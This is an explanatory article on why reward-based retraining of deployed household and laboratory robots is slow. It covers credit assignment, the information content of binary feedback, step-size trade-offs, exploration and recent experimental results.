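# Why retraining on reward signals is a slow and unreliable way to change a robot's behaviour after deployment

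## What does it mean to retrain a deployed robot on rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring the actions it tries and shifting its behaviour toward those that score higher. It became famous through board games and video games, but engineers also use it on robots, and lately on robots already deployed.

Suppose a household robot empties the dishwasher every evening. It handles plates, cutlery and mugs well, but it consistently puts the mugs on the upper shelf when its owner wants them on the lower one. Telling the robot has not worked, and the maker has given the owner two buttons, thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

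Retraining has to change the robot's policy, the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto note in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. In today's robots the policy is usually a neural network, and often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Such a network holds billions of adjustable numbers, with no labels to show which ones determine the shelf where the robot puts a mug.

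One attempt at the task from start to finish, here from picking up a mug to letting go of it, is an episode, or rollout. A reward is a number that scores an action or an episode, say 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Adding up the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode gives the return, often with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

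The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that comes a hundred steps later counts about 37% as much as the same reward received immediately. At γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

Suppose a robot puts a mug on the upper shelf instead of the lower one, and its owner then gives it a thumbs-down. The arm reached, gripped, lifted and turned correctly, and only then moved to the wrong place. At 50 motor commands a second, a twenty-second episode contains 1,000 commands, but the owner gives only one rating for all of them. Working out which earlier actions caused a reward is called credit assignment. The usual tool is a value function, the robot's learned estimate of the return to expect from a situation or an action. In this example, a good value function would drop when the arm rises past the lower shelf, well before the owner gives the rating.

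### The update loop

Retraining repeats the same few steps.

1. The robot acts, running its current policy for one or more episodes.
2. A person or a program scores what happened.
3. The robot or a server stores the episode with its score.
4. A training program uses the stored episodes to adjust the policy.
5. The robot loads the new version and acts again.

The published systems differ most in how they handle storage and updates. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They labelled each episode a success or a failure and converted the labels into rewards: −1 for each time step, 0 at the end of a successful episode and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. With these rewards, the value function is in effect the negative of the estimated number of steps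 left until success.

The training program uses these values to compute an advantage for each stretch of behaviour. The advantage is the rewards collected during the stretch, plus the value at its end, minus the value at its start. Suppose the value is −60 when the robot lifts the mug, meaning that about sixty steps remain. Ten steps later, the robot has collected a reward of −10, the arm is well on its way to the lower shelf, and the value is −42. The advantage is −10 − 42 + 60 = +8, so the stretch went eight steps better than expected. If the arm had headed for the upper shelf and the value had fallen to −90, the advantage would have been −40. The program tags each stretch as positive or negative by comparing its advantage with a threshold for the task, then trains the policy on all the stretches and their tags. At work, the robot runs the policy with the tag set to positive.

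*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a different kind of update, for a policy shared by up to 96 robots. The engineers trained the policy to imitate only successful episodes. To choose which parts to train on more often, the system searched those episodes for stretches that resembled the last few seconds before a failure.

Systems also differ in how often the robot gets a retrained policy. Amin and colleagues collected a batch of episodes, retrained, and put the new policy back on the robot, and a single round often brought a clear improvement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, call this kind of cycle slow to adapt. On their fleet of 16 two-armed robots, the policy kept training on a mixture of old and new episodes while the robots worked, and the robots periodically received the latest version. The mug owner's thumbs-down on Monday can't change what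 the robot does on Tuesday unless the robot has received a retrained policy in between.

*VLRLA* (2026) describes a recent variant that involves no retraining. The VLA's parameters stay fixed, and the policy receives a record of past interactions and their rewards as extra input when it chooses its next actions. Anything the robot learns this way is stored only in that record.

### Where the score comes from

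The simplest source of rewards is the owner's feedback. Each button press, rating or choice between two episodes is one judgement. People score slowly by a robot's standards. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that a human response always comes after the action it concerns, and that it may refer to a single moment or to everything the robot has just done. An owner who gives a thumbs-down as the robot closes a cupboard could be objecting to the shelf it used or to how hard it shut the door.

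A reward model, a learned function that predicts human judgements, can take over part of the person's work. People judge a limited set of episodes, a program fits the reward model to those judgements, and the model then scores as many further episodes as the robot can produce. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes how the makers of ChatGPT trained a reward model on human feedback and optimised a policy against it. For robots, *Robometer* (2026) presents a general-purpose reward model built on comparisons between recorded episodes.

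An automatic success detector can instead score the robot without a person involved at that moment. A camera above the cupboard and an image-recognition program could check whether a mug stands on the lower shelf. Somebody has to build or configure that check first, though, and a manufacturer had little reason to foresee which shelf this owner would prefer. The check also has to test for the right thing, since a detector that looks only for a mug on the lower shelf would pass a chipped one. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding intermediate goals, because a chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game.

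All of these sources provide a score. If the robot puts something on the upper shelf and gets a thumbs-down, the rating of that episode drops, but the rating doesn't indicate which of the many other places in the kitchen would have been right. A correction is input in which a person tells or shows the robot what it should have done instead, such as by saying "the shelf below" or guiding its arm there.

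An intervention is a correction that a person makes by taking control of the robot during an episode. A demonstration is a complete example of the task performed by a person, usually by steering the robot. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that scores are simple to give but often too unspecific to guide the learner, while corrections require the teacher to identify the error and express it. Most robots that learn from rewards today have had some of each kind of teaching. The 96-robot fleet, for instance, began its reward-based phase only after training on demonstrations and interventions.

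### What changes once the robot is in use

Unlike a robot in training, which has no habits worth protecting, the mug robot has a firm habit. Its policy gives nearly all of its probability to the upper shelf. Sutton and Barto write that a reinforcement learner "must discover which actions yield the most reward by trying them". Because the mug robot almost never tries the lower shelf, its owner has few chances to reward that choice.

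Every try also happens in a real kitchen, where it runs in real time, wears motors and grippers, and leaves things for somebody to put back. The fleet engineers had staff to reset the scene between episodes, but a local fault still occurred somewhere among their 96 robots about every 22 minutes, or roughly once per robot for every 35 hours of running. Faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time because the training system restarted failed parts automatically while the other robots kept running. A household with one robot would have no others to continue training during a fault.

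Baraka and colleagues assume a teacher who knows the task but may know nothing about robotics, machine learning or teaching. Retzlaff and colleagues leave developers to decide, once a system is in use, whether it should continue learning, keep a fixed policy or retrain. The mug owner can press a button but probably can't control whether this causes an update or how large the update is.

Finally, the plates must still go where the plates go. One policy produces all of the robot's behaviour, so an update aimed at mugs can disturb glasses. A common safeguard subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference policy, typically the one the robot had before:

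$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *D* measures how far the new policy π departs from the reference policy, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalised. Choosing the wrong shelf is part of the old behaviour too, so the penalty also discourages changing it. To guard further against gradual drift, Amin and colleagues restarted training from the original pretrained network at each round, using all the data gathered so far, instead of building on the previous round's result. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues still called it an open problem to train a VLA on a fleet's experience at scale without losing its generality.

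So the owner should judge performance acceptable only if the changed behaviour meets a stated standard and behaviour that was already right has not become unacceptably worse. For example, the owner might require the robot to put 19 mugs in 20 on the lower shelf and to break or misplace no more glasses than before. Convergence is a weaker condition. It means only that learning has settled on a stable policy, even if that policy is to leave every mug on the worktop.

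### Three ways to be slow

"Slow" can refer to the number of episodes the robot must run, the number of judgements people must give, or the time that passes before the behaviour is right. Retraining can be slow in one of these senses but not another. If the dishwasher holds one mug a day, a hundred episodes take more than three months, although the robot spends only about half an hour on them at twenty seconds each. A hundred robots could collect the same number in one evening if all their owners wanted mugs on the same shelf.

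Sample efficiency measures how few episodes a method needs to reach a given performance, and feedback efficiency measures how few human judgements or corrections it needs. If the owner scores every episode, the number of judgements equals the number of episodes, so better sample efficiency also saves the owner work. A reward model can score episodes in the owner's place. Fifty judgements might be enough to fit one, after which the robot could run thousands of episodes without further feedback, but those episodes would take a long time and cause a lot of wear. A method can therefore need little feedback but many episodes, and "efficient" in a robotics paper may refer to either measure.

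### From a chat room to fleets of robots

People were training a deployed agent through its users' rewards as early as 2000. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a software agent living in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world with a settled community. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank also counted as a weaker signal. The researchers kept Cobot's existing functions running unchanged throughout.

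The log of those five months shows all three drawbacks. Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. That is about one judgement for every twenty actions and an average of twelve per user, though a few devoted users gave far more than that. Cobot did learn policies that matched the preferences of users who showed clear ones. It had just nine actions to choose from, and a bad choice caused only brief irritation.

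Over the next two decades, researchers applied the idea to games and small robots. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi surveyed work from 2010 to 2019 and found people teaching through voice commands, on-screen controls and facial expressions. Much of the testing was in grid worlds and Pac-Man, and some was on small robots such as the Nao. They noted that basic reinforcement learning could need millions of samples to find the best policy, which is impractical for most physical machines. In 2017 *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which *Robometer* draws on, trained a reward model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. ChatGPT made the method famous in 2022.

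Pretrained VLAs let robots begin reward training with useful skills. A policy that can already fold a shirt most of the time produces successes to reward from the first day, and the systems of 2025 and 2026 depend on this. Most of these systems aim to make robots more reliable at tasks such as packaging a phone or restocking groceries. Amin and colleagues ran one experiment close to the mug example, testing whether rewards could remove one specific unwanted habit. A robot folded an orange T-shirt from a fixed starting position, and an episode counted as a success only if the collar faced up.

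These recent projects relied on dedicated operators and raters for scoring. The old chat-room agent is still the closer precedent for ordinary users who reward a machine when they feel like it.

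## Why does one reward change so little?

Suppose the mug owner gives a thumbs-down on Monday, the training program updates the policy overnight, and on Tuesday the robot puts the mug on the upper shelf again. This can happen even when the system is working correctly. If the kitchen has eight shelves, three well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify the right one. Yet a common learning rule, at an ordinary setting, needs about 510 thumbs-downs to reduce the probability of a habitual action from 99% to 50%. Part of the gap comes from how little information a score contains, and the rest from how the learning algorithm uses it.

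### A right-or-wrong score carries one bit at most

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A predictable answer carries less. If an episode succeeds with probability *p*, a right-or-wrong score carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.29 bits at *p* = 0.05 or 0.95, so scores have the most to offer on tasks that the robot gets right about half the time. If the mug robot uses the upper shelf 99 times in 100 and its owner always objects, *H*(0.01) is about 0.08 bits. Once the thumbs-down has become that predictable, it takes more than a dozen scores to carry as much information as one fair yes-or-no answer.

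Telling the robot which of eight equally likely shelves is right gives it log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Telling it only whether its first random guess is right gives it *H*(1/8), or about 0.54 bits on average. One time in eight, the guess is right and the robot gets all 3 bits. Otherwise, the thumbs-down rules out a single shelf, which gives it only 0.19 bits. Learning whether the right shelf is in the upper half of the kitchen would give it a full bit, but the robot can only try one shelf at a time.

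A similar limit applies to the update that the training program computes from the score. Policy gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, make actions more likely when an episode went better than expected and less likely when it went worse. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a short argument for why such an update can carry so little information. The program multiplies a direction, calculated from the robot's own actions, that would make the whole episode more likely by the advantage, which here measures how much better or worse than expected the whole episode went. The direction would be the same whatever the owner wanted, so the owner's wishes affect the update only through the advantage, a single number. If the program rounds that number to one of *B* levels, the update carries at most log₂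 *B* bits of information about those wishes, regardless of the episode's length or the network's size.

In supervised learning, by contrast, the learner gets a target for every token, the fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes. For answers thousands of tokens long, Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning. In one of its experiments, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each came to 320,000 bits of information, or 40 kilobytes. The estimate may hold only for policy gradients. An algorithm that also learned to predict what the robot's cameras will see next could learn much more from the same episode. If the starting policy never earns a reward, however, every advantage is zero and the program learns nothing.

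*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of training data, although it studies language models solving maths problems, not robots. In supervised training, the model sees a worked solution to each problem and learns to reproduce every token of it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes *k* solutions of its own and a program marks each one right or wrong. Because the model wrote the solutions itself, only the marks give it new information. They carry at most *k* · *H*(*R*) bits per problem, where *H*(*R*) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of a mark. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so the total is at most *k* bits.

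Because a reward carries so little information, the researchers expected that a model could learn from it by training very few parameters. They froze a model with 7 billion parameters and trained as few as 13 extra numbers, 26 bytes in all. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model scored 76%. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised the score to 91% and supervised training raised it to 83%. The researchers argue that a worked solution mixes necessary steps with incidental wording, and the model can't separate the two, whereas a reward depends only on success. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) similarly argues that rewards supply far fewer bits, but that all of those bits concern the task.

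This is evidence against the idea that little information must mean little learning, but the gain may be smaller than it looks. Elsewhere in the same paper, the original model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, which would make the gain less than four points. Morris and colleagues also say that similar problems may have appeared in this model family's pretraining data. Training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, which adds up to 90,000 marks for an update that fits into 208 bits. The mug robot is similar in that it can already reach the lower shelf and needs only a small change, but its owner can't mark 90,000 attempts as a program can.

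*H*(*p*) is only an upper limit on the information in a press. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a completely inattentive rater can still produce an even split of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each press then has the maximum entropy of 1 bit but contains no information about which behaviour is better. When attention is low, the information falls with the square of attention, so halving attention leaves about a quarter of the information.

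The standard remedy is to ask for scores where the outcome is uncertain, for example by showing the owner only episodes on which the robot's own estimates disagree. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds that bits are a means to reward, so an agent has to weigh what it gives up to get each bit against how useful that bit is. A robot could collect a full bit per episode by attempting tasks with an even chance of success, even if nobody cared about those tasks. The essay *bits per sample*, which is about language models, splits learning efficiency into samples per unit of computation and bits per sample. The household robot is short of days, because it gets only one mug a day and at most one bit from each.

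### One verdict, many choices

So far the owner has judged a single choice. Suppose the owner also cares where along the shelf the mug stands and which way its handle points, with eight options for each, and gives a thumbs-up only if everything is right. With *k* choices and *m* options for each, there are *mᵏ* combinations. A robot that works through them without repeating any finds the right one after an average of

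$$\frac{m^k + 1}{2}$$

episodes. The table compares this with what happens if the owner gives a separate verdict on each choice, so that the robot can search all the choices at the same time and keep each one once it is right.

| Choices (8 options each) | Episodes with one verdict for everything | Episodes with a verdict on each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 256.5 | 6.5 |

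A third choice adds less than one episode for the robot whose choices are judged separately, and 224 for the other robot. The calculation ignores the fact that a real policy repeats itself, which makes the search longer. Picking at random from the 512 combinations, with repeats, would take 512 episodes on average. The search could also be shorter than calculated, because many owners would give a thumbs-up to a mug on the right shelf with its handle the wrong way round.

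Engineers rarely leave a robot to search blindly like this. They train a value function, most simply with a one-step update:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here *Q* is the estimated return from taking action *aₜ* in situation *sₜ*, and α is the step size. The update moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. If all the estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the first successful episode changes only the estimate for the final command. The second also changes the estimate for the command before it, and each later success reaches one command further back. In a 20-second episode with 1,000 commands, the first command's estimate doesn't change until the thousandth success. This assumes the robot follows the same path every time and the program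 makes one update per step, in order.

A multi-step return speeds this up by adding the actual rewards from the next *n* steps before using an estimate for the rest. With *n* = 50, the final reward reaches the start of the episode after 20 successes, and with the full return it takes only one. But a long return is noisy because it depends on everything that happens afterwards, so a good first movement gets a poor return if the gripper slips fifteen seconds later.

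Replay also reduces this delay. The program stores old episodes and updates from them repeatedly, so the effect of a reward can spread to earlier steps overnight while the robot is idle. A policy that outputs a full second of movement at a time shortens the chain from 1,000 commands to 20 decisions. All these techniques pass on the information in the score faster, but none adds information about what the owner wanted.

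Discounting can weaken the signal even after it arrives. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained robots with a discount factor of 0.98 on episodes of up to 400 steps. A reward of 1 that comes 400 steps later has a discounted value of about 0.0003.

In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, a learner can improve when its only feedback is one right-or-wrong label after each episode. Its regret, the total shortfall over *N* episodes compared with the best possible policy, grows no faster than about √*N*. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√*N*, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

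Reinforcement learning with a reward at every step has the same √*N* growth. The late label makes the multipliers in Chatterji and colleagues' guarantee larger. These multipliers depend on the length of the episode, the number of situations and how lopsided the labels can get. Chatterji and colleagues measure lopsidedness with κ, the inverse of the slope of the curve that turns an episode's quality into a probability of success. At even odds κ is 4, and if some episodes have a 95% chance of success, it is at least 21. Very predictable labels therefore make the guarantee worse, and they also lower *H*(*p*).

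The proof assumes a finite list of situations and actions, a known way of summarising each episode in numbers, and labels that follow a logistic curve. A camera-driven robot in a kitchen meets none of these conditions exactly. Because the result is an upper bound, the extra multipliers might come partly from the method of proof. The proof does show that late feedback alone doesn't make learning impossible.

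On physical robots, Liu and colleagues found a more specific fault in how training programs assign credit. They studied successful episodes in which the robot worked normally at first, then went wrong, for example by grasping badly or drifting in the wrong direction, until a person took over and rescued the task. Because such an episode ends in success, the usual update passes the final reward back through the poor stretch as though it had helped. With HIL-SERL, an established method for training robots with human interventions, the value estimates for these stretches exceeded the returns by 0.019 to 0.114 in all five tasks tested. A policy that maximises these estimates will tend to repeat the mistakes.

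Their remedy, PACT, uses a small model, trained on 20 demonstrations per task, to estimate how far along the task is. If estimated progress falls shortly before a person takes over, PACT marks that stretch as poor and lowers its value targets. The size of the reduction depends on how much higher the value function rates the robot's action than the person's at takeover. PACT applies most of the reduction toward the end of the stretch, where the blame is clearest.

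Average success over the five tasks rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, it rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. PACT also pushes the policy directly toward the person's corrective actions, so better sharing of credit doesn't explain the whole gain. Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a block-insertion task. After thirty minutes, the full method succeeded in 90% of attempts, a version without the push in 80%, and a version without the credit correction in 60%.

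By the researchers' own measure, the corrected values were less accurate than before in four of the five tasks. They fell below the returns by 0.042 to 0.152. But the return from a rescued episode overstates the robot's ability, because a person earned part of it, so a lower estimate may be closer to what the robot could manage alone. Liu and colleagues describe the correction as a push in the right direction, not a precise value for each step. They also warn that the progress model may misjudge tasks that are repetitive or in which progress naturally goes backwards for a while.

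### Why the program takes small steps

Suppose the training program knows exactly which action to blame. It still adjusts that action's value only part of the way. With a single choice and no later consequences, the update is

$$Q \leftarrow Q + a\,(r - Q)$$

where *a* is the step size, also called the learning rate. Say the mug robot values the upper shelf at 1.0 and the lower one at 0.2, always picks the higher value, and gets a reward of −1 for each mug on the upper shelf. After *n* punishments the upper shelf has a value of −1 + 2(1 − *a*)ⁿ. At *a* = 0.1 the value goes from 1.0 to 0.80, 0.62, 0.46, 0.31 and 0.18, so the robot switches after five punishments. At *a* = 0.01 it switches after 51.

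With *a* = 1 it would switch after one. The trouble is that it would then obey every later score just as completely, including accidental ones. Take an action that earns +1 nine times in ten and −1 the tenth time, perhaps because a mug slipped. Its true average is 0.8, and individual scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.6. An estimate with a constant step size never settles down completely. In the long run it keeps wandering with a standard deviation of

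$$0.6\sqrt{\frac{a}{2-a}}$$

which is about 0.35 at *a* = 0.5, 0.14 at *a* = 0.1 and 0.04 at *a* = 0.01. If a rival action has a true average of 0.7, a robot using *a* = 0.1 will often rank the two in the wrong order. At *a* = 0.01 it will usually get them right, but it will need ten times as many punishments to drop a bad habit.

The same trade-off appears in policy gradient methods. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses one of several actions and receives a noisy reward. With two actions, a step size slightly smaller than the gap between their average rewards works well. With more actions, Lattimore's guarantee requires a step size on the order of the gap squared, divided by a logarithm of the number of rounds. Halving the gap therefore cuts the required step size to a quarter, and the bound on regret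 is inversely proportional to the step size.

Lattimore also constructed a case in which larger steps fail. Two actions are nearly equally good and many others are much worse. The learner soon abandons the bad actions, but in the process it becomes almost certain of one of the top two, effectively at random. If it picked the wrong one, it must then undo a strong preference using a tiny difference in reward. The analysis treats learning as a continuous process. A companion paper, Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves a similar guarantee for ordinary step-by-step learning and calls the small step size it requires "disappointing".

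An earlier proof that Lattimore cites shows that such a learner eventually settles on the best action, if there is a unique one, at any step size. A step that is too large therefore delays this outcome, possibly enormously, but does not prevent it.

The other reason for small steps is that an update aimed at mugs can disturb how the robot places glasses. For a small step, this side effect is roughly proportional to the overlap between the two gradients, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to change each behaviour. Suppose the overlap makes the log-odds for glasses shift 30% as far as those for mugs. Reducing the probability *p* that the robot puts a mug on the upper shelf from 99% to 50% lowers the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by 4.6. The log-odds of putting a glass in its correct place then fall by about 1.4, which lowers that probability from 99% to 96%.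 Although no glasses were scored, the robot now misplaces about one in 26 instead of one in 100.

The 30% is invented for illustration, and in a real network the overlap could be large, negligible or even helpful. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models forgot less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training. Small steps don't remove the overlap, but they give the program time to mix episodes with glasses into the training data, and to stop when the robot starts to handle glasses worse.

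Averaging is the usual remedy for noise. The average of 25 scores has a fifth of the noise of a single score, so the program can take a larger step in the averaged direction, but it needs 25 scores to do so. The program could instead store one thumbs-down and apply it 51 times at *a* = 0.01, which would flip the choice in the shelf example overnight. This has the same effect on the choice's value as applying the score once at *a* = 0.4, so the owner presses the button less often, but a mistaken press does correspondingly more damage.

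### A confident policy rarely tries anything else

In the shelf example the robot switched completely as soon as one value fell below the other. A policy can instead hold a probability for each action and choose at random accordingly. In the common softmax form, each action *i* has a preference θᵢ and a probability πᵢ proportional to e raised to that preference. Lattimore analyses the plainest policy gradient update for such a policy:

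$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + a\,(\mathbb{1}_i - \pi_i)\,r$$

where 𝟙ᵢ is 1 if the robot chose action *i* and 0 if it didn't.

Give the mug robot just two actions, with probability *p* for the upper shelf. Let *d* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) be the log-odds of the habit, which equals the difference between the two preferences. A mug on the upper shelf earns −1 and a mug on the lower shelf earns 0. Each punishment lowers the preference for the upper shelf by *a*(1 − *p*) and raises the other by the same amount, so *d* falls by 2*a*(1 − *p*), which is 2*a*/(1 + eᵈ). An episode on the lower shelf has a reward of 0 and changes nothing. Treating the small steps as continuous, the number of punishments needed to bring the robot to even odds, where *d* = 0, is

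$$n = \int_0^d \frac{1+e^x}{2a}\,dx = \frac{d + e^d - 1}{2a}$$

At a step size of 0.1, this gives the following numbers.

| Initial probability of the upper shelf | Initial log-odds *d* | Probability after one punishment | Punishments to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 68.7% | about 11 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 89.8% | about 51 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 98.998% | about 510 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 99.89998% | about 5,000 |

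If a robot follows a habit 99% of the time, the first thumbs-down changes that rate by 0.002 percentage points. About nine-tenths of the 510 punishments are needed to bring the rate from 99% to 90%, a change an owner would barely notice. The whole process takes about 540 episodes, including the few in which the robot happens to use the lower shelf. At one mug a day, that is a year and a half, after which the robot still puts half the mugs in the wrong place.

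These figures depend on strong simplifications. The policy has two adjustable numbers and chooses between two shelves, whereas a VLA uses billions of shared parameters to output continuous movements. The owner scores every episode and never makes a mistake. The program updates after each score and uses each score only once. The step size of 0.1 is also arbitrary, and doubling it would halve every number in the last column. The ratios don't depend on the step size, so under this rule a 99% habit always takes about 47 times as many punishments as a 70% habit.

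The owner can speed up retraining by rewarding the right choice as well as punishing the wrong one. When the robot chooses the upper shelf 99% of the time, a thumbs-up worth +1 for the lower shelf moves the log-odds 99 times as far as a thumbs-down for the upper one. With both, the average number of episodes needed falls to fewer than 300. It doesn't fall further because the robot at first tries the lower shelf only about once in a hundred episodes.

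Many training programs subtract the expected score before each update to reduce noise, which makes learning depend even more on these rare tries. If the expected score is −0.99, another −1 has an advantage of only −0.01 and produces almost no update. On average the robot learns at the same rate as before, but nearly all of the learning now happens in the few episodes in which it uses the lower shelf.

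With more than two actions, punishment can also drive a robot into a different bad habit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. These could be choosing the lower, middle and upper shelf, respectively. The paper compares two runs, both of which started with a 94% probability of choosing the worst action. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. The updates contained no noise, because the program used the exact average effect of every action.

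*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains how this trap works. An action's preference grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. When the policy almost always uses the middle shelf, the best shelf has a good advantage but a tiny probability, so its preference grows very slowly. Occasional visits to the bad shelf lower the average reward, which gives the middle shelf a positive advantage too. Because the middle shelf's probability is close to 1, its preference grows at nearly the full rate of that advantage. In this example, the best shelf's preference grows faster than the middle shelf's only while the best shelf is at least four times as likely to be chosen as the bad one.

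*On the Global Convergence Rates* proves that a policy learns much faster when it starts with equal probabilities for all actions, but a robot already in use starts with whatever its maker trained into it. Good training also reduces the variety of a policy's actions, which entropy measures. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on language models, proves that a policy's largest possible entropy falls as its success rate rises above that of random choice. If a robot must choose among eight shelves and one counts as right, a random policy has an entropy of 3 bits. A policy that is right half the time can have at most 2.4 bits, and one that is right 99% of the time at most 0.11.

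The oldest remedy is to add randomness deliberately. Lu and colleagues describe a standard rule that picks an action at random with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. With ε = 0.1 and eight shelves, the robot tries the correct shelf in 1.25% of episodes, or once in 80 on average. It also puts 7.5% of the mugs on shelves that are neither its usual one nor the one the owner wants. These figures assume that the robot randomises its choice of shelf. If it randomised individual motor commands instead, its arm would shake on the way to the upper shelf.

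Lu and colleagues describe another method that makes exploration more purposeful. The program trains several value functions on slightly different versions of the data, picks one at random and follows it for a while before picking again. If it picks one that favours the lower shelf, the robot goes all the way there, which gives the owner a useful action to score. After years of consistent training on the upper shelf, however, all the value functions may favour the upper shelf.

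A program can also add an entropy bonus to the reward, which keeps every action's probability away from zero. Mei and Osband note that this speeds up learning but makes the policy settle on a compromise between reward and variety. In the kitchen, the robot would keep misplacing some mugs unless the program later removed the bonus.

Mei and Osband propose weighting each action's contribution to the update by a factor that depends on its advantage times its surprisal, −ln π, which is large for rare actions. At their standard setting, a success by an action with a probability of 1% and an advantage of +0.5 gets a weight of about 0.91, while an equally rare failure with an advantage of −0.5 gets about 0.09. This removes most of the bad shelf's effect of making the middle shelf look good, and in the example with the three rewards, the policy escaped far sooner than with the plain update.

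The method helps less when a robot's only problem is that it never tries the right shelf. Mei and Osband prove a limit on how long the version that ignores failures can take to escape a habit, but that limit still grows in inverse proportion to how often the policy departs from the habit. Their guarantee also assumes separate preferences for each situation. In their counterexample, situations share parameters, as they do in any neural network, and the policy gets stuck short of the optimum. In a test on images of handwritten digits, however, a small network with shared parameters recovered from bad starting points faster with the method than with the ordinary update.

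A person can also make the rare action happen by guiding the arm to the lower shelf, or by filling the upper shelf with bowls so that the robot has to put the mug somewhere else. The bowls could produce more lower-shelf episodes in a week than the robot's own exploration would in a year. But they also change the camera images, so a policy that learns to use the lower shelf when the upper one is full may go back to the upper shelf once the bowls are gone.

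## How many episodes and hours do physical robots need?

Under the simple learning rule in the last section, the mug robot needed about 300 to 540 episodes before it used the lower shelf half the time. Engineers working with real robots improve on that rule by starting from a pretrained policy, reusing old episodes many times and letting people step in. Their fastest systems now learn a narrow skill in less than an hour. As recently as 2018, the grasping system QT-Opt learned from about 580,000 grasps.

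### Skills learned within an hour

The best evidence for fast retraining is *VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which trained robots on nine chemistry laboratory tasks, such as pushing a rubber stopper into a bottle, fitting a tip to a pipette and brushing out a test tube with two arms. Some tasks allowed an error of only a quarter of a millimetre. Each task had its own policy, which started as the pretrained VLA π0.5 and learned from demonstrations before practising with rewards. This practice took 45.8 minutes per task on average, from 23 minutes for putting out an alcohol lamp to 87 for brushing the test tube.

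The robots then succeeded in 177 of 180 trials, or 98.3%. Versions of π0.5 trained on more demonstrations but no rewards succeeded in 67.8%. About 100 episodes, a small number for reinforcement learning, fit into 45.8 minutes at the final speed of 27.6 seconds per episode. Fewer fit if someone has to tidy the bench between episodes.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement*, started from much weaker policies. After training on ten demonstrations, their robot arm plugged a charger into a socket in only 5% of attempts. Within 30 minutes of practice with their method, RAPolicy, it was succeeding every time, and it later passed all 20 test trials. HIL-SERL, which PACT was compared with in the last section, also reached 100% on this task but took the full 60 minutes.

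With the same learning rule and number of demonstrations, the same robot did less well on other tasks. By the end of training, which lasted one to two hours per task, it wiped writing off a whiteboard in 70% of its attempts and stacked one block on another in 60%. In separate tests of 20 trials, the rates were 80% and 70%. These are large gains over starting rates of 10% and 0%, but stacking the block 14 times in 20 is still far below the mug owner's standard of 19 in 20.

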